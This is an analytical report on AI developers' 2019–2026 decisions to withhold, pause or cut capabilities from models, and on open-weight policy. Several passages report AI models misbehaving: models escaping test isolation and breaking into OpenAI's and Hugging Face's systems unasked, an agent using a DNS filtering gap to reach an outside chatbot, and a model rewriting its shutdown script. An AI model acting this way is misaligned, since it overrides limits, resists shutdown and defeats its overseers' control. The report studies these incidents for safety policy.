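OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper describing the model and released a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

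OpenAI said it was worried that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but said it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give everyone time to discuss the problem. It was therefore arguing that even a short delay was worth having. Its reasoning included a fear of copying, but not of theft.

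OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse and let outside researchers study the bigger models. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The May version scored 6.07.

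Others were already reproducing the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had rebuilt the full version with free computing from Google and would post it. After talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to, mostly because he did not want to undermine a norm of caution that might matter more for a later model. His copy was also much weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, posted their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that anyone with that much money could do the same.

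Outsiders therefore had something similar after about six months, and OpenAI's last ten weeks of withholding achieved almost nothing. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a comparable model in a day for $672.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and that its own detector caught about 95% of the model's text. The lack of visible harm before November was probably because GPT-2 was not very dangerous, rather than because the delay had worked, since the feared flood of fake text did not follow even after anyone could download the full model. In the inequality p × h × d > B, h was small, but OpenAI could not have known that for certain in February.

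### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

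After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write a program that exploits it. When Anthropic tested this on flaws in the Firefox browser, its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, a developer can't easily renounce the hacking ability without also giving up better programming ability.

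Anthropic gave model access to a group of large companies and organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic withheld only public access, since it had finished the model and had never planned to post the weights.

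The company's reasoning was almost the reverse of the argument from cheap copying. It expected similar abilities to spread soon whatever it did, and wanted defenders to use the time before then. OpenAI later took up the same idea in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last.

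The restriction had no end date. Anthropic said it did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but hoped to sell models of the same class once it had better safeguards. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online group had been using the model without permission since the first day, through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. They had access to the service but not the weights, so Anthropic could cut them off.

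AISI's tests show roughly how soon others caught up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale later in April, succeeded in two of ten, and Kimi K3 followed in July with one in ten. So Anthropic had the only model that could do this for about three weeks, and the public waited three to four months for an open model that could sometimes complete the attack.

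### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses began because of what its own models did during testing, whereas Anthropic had worried about what customers would do with a model. In July 2026, in an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to.

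On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not the company plans to release it. This requirement is sensible because a model can do damage before it is released.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models the company planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026),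 this was the first time the company had paused any development for safety.

OpenAI said it was concerned about monitoring its models, keeping them contained, and making them behave as intended. It did not mention the risk that someone would steal the weights. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI needed to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is a reason to build defences quickly, but not a reason to stop training.

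OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI released Astra to the public that autumn, despite the earlier pause.

A second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September, an AI agent being trained on a search task used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the gap in two independent places. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the account OpenAI published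 on 18 November.

OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which this had happened. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the company would begin a new run and do more to keep the model from straying from its task. Of these episodes, this came closest to giving up a model, but OpenAI abandoned the run because of the model's behaviour and intended to train a replacement.

The November account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, mostly explains the rules that resulted from these events. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. After a release, it looks for customers who are copying its models by distillation, along with those who misuse them for hacking or biological weapons. This monitoring applies to products already on sale and had nothing to do with the decision to pause.

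### Anthropic's speed limit and its delay

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. The limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

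Anthropic said it would start with a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. During the wait, Anthropic bars its own researchers from using the model to make future models more capable, though they can presumably keep using the previous model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) is unimpressed by the offer and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that dangerous AI might be six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The longer wait might give people time to react to a bad result, whereas the shorter one could easily pass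 before outside testers had finished their work.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay that does concern copying. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text, from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was "primarily" to give the company time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it acts as its developers intend, and "the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety projects.

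Some reports, such as 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, say that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on Tuesday 1 December that they would slow down to secure their weights and work on alignment. 程 is almost certainly referring to two essays dated 30 November, when it was already Tuesday in Beijing. The delay and the concern about weights come from Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people stay in charge.

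Anthropic was therefore holding back development, at least for a while, and explicitly gave fear of theft as one reason. It makes sense to improve security before there is anything to steal, but six weeks seems very unlikely to be enough for a company that can stop most criminals to become able to stop a major intelligence service.

A postponement is much easier to justify than giving up a model, as the earlier invented numbers show. Suppose the benefit of 10 units is spread evenly over a year, after which the model is obsolete. Six weeks of delay then costs

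10 × 6/52 ≈ 1.2

Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so this estimate assumes a thief would otherwise need nine months to catch up. With a yearly harm of 4 units, a certain theft would do 4 × 0.75 = 3 units of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the extra security cuts the chance of theft by about 38 percentage points. Giving up the model would lose 10 units to prevent at most 3, so it would not be worthwhile even if theft were certain. But if the yearly harm were 40 units, a certain theft would do 30. A cut of 4 points would then justify the delay, and a chance of theft above one in three would justify not training the model.

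### The charge of marketing

Since GPT-2, people have accused the companies of exaggerating how dangerous their models are. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, complained in 2019 that OpenAI was hyping its model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. In April 2026 Altman, whose company had withheld GPT-2, called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview fear-based marketing.

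A related accusation is that warnings help whoever is already ahead, because rules and pauses hold back the competition. Scientific American notes that Anthropic has called for slowing a race in which it is a front-runner. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic went public in a share sale that raised $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the six-week delay to hurt the company much, although the essay contained other news that they may have liked.

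In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic has kept warning about risks and asking for regulation even when it was accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. In the later essay he says that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI says that its new security work has been very expensive and has delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. Such expense makes it less likely that these precautions are only advertising.

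The companies' motives matter less than whether their claims are true, which outsiders can sometimes check. Mythos Preview was good marketing, but it was also a real advance in hacking. AISI tested it and found that it did what no earlier model had done. The security company AISLE made the announcement somewhat less impressive by showing that small, cheap open models could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had described. But AISLE had given those models the relevant pieces of code, and much of the difficulty is finding them among millions of lines.

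The training delay is harder to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether it might be "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to spend the time on their later training anyway, which would make January a natural date to start the next group. Another commenter replies that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but employees can't expose a company for stretching the truth about a schedule that was never firm. Independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and they may provide better evidence if they are free to report what they find.

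Anthropic hopes that its good practices will push competitors to match them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes competitors to race too. This criticism would hold even if Amodei were completely sincere. Anthropic has spent years speeding everyone up, so even with a six-week delay, AI may be further along than if the company had never existed.

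### Postponing a model and giving one up

No laboratory has publicly given up training a model because its weights would spread. Anthropic has come closest, but it only changed the date when training would start.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the companies' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the developer has suitable protections. These are promises to wait until the protections are ready, whereas a developer that renounced a model for fear of copying would be concluding that the protections will never be good enough.

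Amodei rejects that conclusion. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. That risk is the r × L term in the earlier inequality, the loss if a rival alone has the technology. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. On this view, the danger that an authoritarian state will steal the weights is a reason to guard them better and stay ahead, whereas Meselson thought the danger of copying was a reason not to have the weapon.

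There could be cases that outsiders haven't heard of, since a decision not to start a training run leaves little trace. But a company that gave up a model for this reason would have little cause to hide it. It could announce the decision without revealing how to build the model, and would probably get at least as much praise as Anthropic did for waiting six weeks.

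## Open releases with dangerous abilities removed or tested

Instead of withholding a model, a developer can try to make it bad at dangerous tasks, such as hacking or helping people make biological weapons, and then post the weights for anyone to download. If this works, hospitals and researchers can run the model on their own machines, while criminals gain little from it.

A safeguard in an openly released model has to keep working after strangers have altered the model, and they can cheaply reverse refusal training. Some developers have therefore left dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can do less harm even if its refusal training is reversed. Others attack their own model before releasing it, to learn how dangerous someone else could make it.

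### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the whole collection and the others on versions from which they had removed documents that might teach a model about biological weapons.

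The researchers filtered hundreds of millions of documents in two stages. A program first searched each document for a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% passed because they contained fewer than two. A small language model then classified the rest by their meaning, and the researchers kept those it labeled harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the main collection.

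The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. Earlier protections, which developers added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, the largest attack in the experiment. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

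This is a big improvement on refusal training, but the attack was still small compared with the original training. For a given model, the computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack cost about

300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

as much as training the model. If the same fraction applied to a model whose training run cost $100 million, the attack would cost about $55,000. That would deter many criminals but not a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. The filtered models survived this attack, so the true cost of undoing the protection may be higher. It could also be lower for large models, which tend to learn from fewer examples. There seem to be no published measurements of how this resistance changes with size, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment.

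O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, as a search tool might supply it. A second technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models less able to do this. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. The experiment measured only what the models knew, using multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to the dangerous ones. It did not test whether they could help somebody carry out laboratory work.

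The Arc Institute in California and its partners filtered the genetic data for their model Evo 2 in a similar way. Evo 2 works much like a language model, but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next word. It learned from the genomes of more than 128,000 species, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. Because the developers meant to post the weights, they left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so the model predicted those viruses' sequences poorly.

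Evo 2 remained good at bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025 researchers reported using it to design one that infected *E. coli* in the laboratory and did better than a natural one. So the filter could remove one kind of virus and leave another. The result also shows why the filter matters, since such a model can help design a working virus of a kind it was trained on. But the protection is not permanent. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing kind of data and reported that part of the missing ability came back.

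Results from 2026 give little reason to trust the protections on large open models. Kimi K3's safeguards failed in the British and American tests without anyone having to retrain the model, and AISI has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models as they get better at hacking, according to The Decoder. Moonshot tried removing data for its next model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

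Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

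Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the cuts, which developers rarely do in public. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

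| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the extra training would have raised the score by 57 points. The cuts prevented fewer than 10 of those points, or about a sixth, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its last one.

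Near the top of a scale, a drop in points can understate the effect. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can simply try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a score of 90.5% in three attempts would imply a chance of about 54% each time, since

1 − (1 − 0.54)³ ≈ 0.90

For the released model, the chance would be about 42%. An attacker would need four or five attempts to match three with the uncut version. This estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances slightly, because the released model may fail at some tasks no matter how often it tries.

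The result is weaker evidence about filtering in general than it seems, because Moonshot did not train K3.1 Pro from scratch. The announcement on Kimi's website describes it as Kimi K3 with a great deal more training. K3.1 Pro therefore started with whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text. Moonshot left security material and exercises out of the later training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models without the dangerous material from the start.

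Hacking ability may also be harder to remove than knowledge of pathogens. A model that has never read about a particular virus can't easily work out the details from the rest of biology. But finding a flaw in a program mostly takes a good understanding of programs, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos Preview. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. To do that, someone would have to train a large model from scratch without security material, at great expense, and test it.

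Kimi K3 ran its own code in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the 41 in the British and American tests, so Moonshot's tasks are evidently easier. The 41 tasks involved V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The 81% score on Moonshot's tasks is worrying, but it doesn't mean the model could break into four browsers out of five.

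Tencent, another Chinese company, announced a model called Hy4 on 4 November that was meant to help with cyber defence but not attack. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), Tencent left out material on writing hacking tools and breaking into systems, but trained the model to find flaws and help fix them. Its testers found no sign of increased risk, and it promised to release the weights later with a safety report. Defence and attack will be difficult to keep separate, because attackers also need to find flaws, and a model that understands a flaw well enough to help fix it may not need separate training to exploit it.

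Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a good reason to keep the defensive ability to find flaws, because a model without it would be useless for these checks.

### Training a model to misbehave before releasing it

After removing data, a developer still doesn't know whether the ability is gone or how easily someone could restore it. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained a nearly finished version to be as dangerous as they could make it.

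OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it almost never refused them and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with expert material and a web browser, and separately on hacking contests. OpenAI did not release these versions.

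OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. In biology, "High" means giving a novice real help in creating a known threat. The company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model fell short of that level. On one of the company's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model below "High", but it scored lower than o3 on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

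The other question was marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the version retrained for misuse scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models this way, so the gap probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

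OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, which is a reason for some suspicion. But it had better training tools than almost any attacker, and it published a result that suggested its own precaution had done little. It had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect. They also suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker might gain just as little by putting the biology data back.

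This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything it flagged. If half of a large collection of biology texts is removed, the rest still contains most of the facts. Together, *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot's result suggest that filtering gives a developer little protection unless the developer filters early and thoroughly and accepts losing some harmless text.

This kind of testing is much more informative than counting how often the released model refuses, because the model tested is close to what an attacker would have. But it covers only what OpenAI could do in the summer of 2025. Anyone can apply later methods to the same weights, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if those methods change the result.

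### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on when to post a model's weights. It has usually posted them under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them, and it says it will stay committed to open weights. It now requires separate approvals for posting the weights and for offering the model through its own website, so it may sell access to a model without letting people download it.

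The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means deceiving or persuading people on a large scale, and loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. According to 程, DeepSeek asks what a model can do in each area, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

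DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without its service filters, because those filters stay on its own servers when someone downloads the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time with them off.

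Turning off the filters is a milder test than OpenAI's, which also involved retraining the model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is inclined to. The distinction is useful for a model that stays on the company's servers, but less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the inclination back in.

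DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk area. It compares the model with the strongest open model available and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before posting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A comparison with fixed red lines, safeguards, tests without service filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
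| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

For L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, and must consider releasing the model in stages. The committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

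Grading each area separately is sensible because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best at something dangerous. The safety margin is the weakest part. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis. Each model will come with a statement of the risks assessed and the reasons for release, but outsiders may have to take the size of the margin on trust. Also, most of the committee's members work for a company that wants to release its models.

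Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document was already gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and quotes from copies that readers had saved. ChinaTechNews, writing a day later, treated the policy as current and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or taken the file down to correct it. Until DeepSeek explains the removal, the policy is better evidence of what the company was considering than of what it will do.

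### A limit that moves

OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all judge a release partly by what others have already released. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its modest cuts to the model's hacking ability made a difference by this standard, because they kept the released model from beating DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's own test, as the uncut model would have.

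The case for judging releases this way is that withholding what people can already download protects nobody. The counterfactual delay d in the inequality p × h × d > B is then zero, so any benefit justifies the release. A company that held back a model inferior to those already available would also lose customers.

But the comparison changes with every release. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some test of dangerous ability and the best closed model scores 80 (invented figures). Several companies then release open models in turn, each scoring 4 points higher than the last. After five releases, the best open model scores 80. If the best closed model has meanwhile reached 100, each of these releases was L2, and each company could truthfully say it had added only 4 points. Yet the public now has the weights of a model that would have been L3 if released at the start.

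A model of fixed ability therefore stays at L3 only until the closed developers move on to more capable models, which may not take long, since open models are only a few months behind. DeepSeek would be postponing the release, much as Anthropic postponed a training run, and the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to build defences.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow, and that advice applies well here. If every company released only models weaker than the best open one, open models would stop getting more dangerous. But L2 exists to let a company exceed that limit, and each company that uses it raises the level against which the next release is compared. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this. According to 程, it requires the company to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That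 would help if the committee sometimes refused a release because of the cumulative figure.

Comparisons with closed models can also mislead because an attacker whom the best closed models refuse to help may gain a great deal from slightly less capable open weights, as with Kimi K3. OpenAI partly allowed for refusals by testing a version of o3 that did not refuse, because a determined attacker might get past its safeguards. That test shows how much a closed model could help the most successful attackers, but most people who try to misuse one will get less help.

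An open model can add risk even when a stronger one is already available. A slightly weaker model may run on much cheaper hardware and so reach people who could not use the best one. It may also lack protections that the best one has. If the leading open model had been trained without data on dangerous pathogens, and a rival with nearly the same general score had been trained with that data, comparing their scores would miss the main difference. DeepSeek's separate grades for each risk area should reveal that difference, but not a difference in hardware requirements.

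Unlike the tiers in DeepSeek's policy, the red lines do not depend on what others release. They come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and they describe a danger by where someone deploys the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do. But DeepSeek requires a check against the red lines only for models at L2 or above. If another company released an open model that crossed a red line in biology, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model might cross it too, but it would now be L1. DeepSeek could still refuse to release it under the general rule against unacceptable risks, but the tiers would no longer require the check.

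## Governments and the 2026 dispute over open weights

DeepSeek wrote its own rules for posting weights and can change them. A government could set rules that a company can't change, but by December 2026 neither the United States nor China had publicly stopped a developer from posting a model, though both had considered restrictions. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese company released an open model nearly as capable as the best American models, and American AI companies began arguing in public about what their government should do.

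### Monitoring, then licensing

In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

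NTIA admitted that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after somebody had released a dangerous model, which is a weakness because nobody can recall released weights. But NTIA also told the government to measure how far open models trail closed ones. This partly solves the problem because today's closed models give some idea of what open models will soon be able to do. In July 2026 AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, so a government relying on tests of closed models would have about that long to decide what to do before open models caught up.

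In January 2025, just before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The rule exempted weights that anyone could already download, because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so each release of a stronger open model would have loosened the controls on closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

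A year later it used export law much more aggressively. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. The government later reversed the order. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that executives thought the order might hurt the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad.

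Using a model on its developer's servers is an unusual kind of export, since the weights stay on those servers. But a single order had turned off two of the world's best models, which would be impossible with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month. On the day the weights came out, Amit Eyal Govrin reported in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that the model had already taken first place in a public ranking for building web pages, just ahead of Claude Fable 5. K3 also beat two other American models on a set of programming tests at roughly 40% lower cost. It was much weaker than the best American models at hacking, but that doesn't matter to a customer who wants a website.

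Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Some officials were reportedly thinking of banning American companies from using Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning foreign developers that had used distillation to steal from American companies. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, doubted that K3 had been distilled from Fable 5. Fable 5 had not been on sale for long, and the June order had kept it switched off for part of that time.

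On 24 July the chip company Nvidia and others published a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft also posted. More than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed it. They argue that open models let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own or depending on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they say defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They also ask policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft.

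Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and cloud companies can rent out an open model without paying to train it. The decisions by OpenAI and Google to sign are harder to explain, since both depend on selling closed models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's position. Within days, both OpenAI and Google had signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to refuse.

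### Anthropic's answer

In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, and he suggests that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. This is the r × L term again, the loss from a rival having the technology. Cheap copying matters for his second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones for such attacks. But he sees no use in stopping American businesses from running open models, because the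 attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He instead asks for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it.

Amodei accepts much of the industry letter but not its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The claim is more convincing for software, which companies can often patch within days.

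### When a test becomes a ban

Masnick replied in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Car making is one example. Sacks and others had also warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors.

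A test could have the same effect as a ban for the best open models. A realistic test of an open model has to ignore its refusal training, while a closed model with identical weights might pass because of the safeguards in its developer's service.

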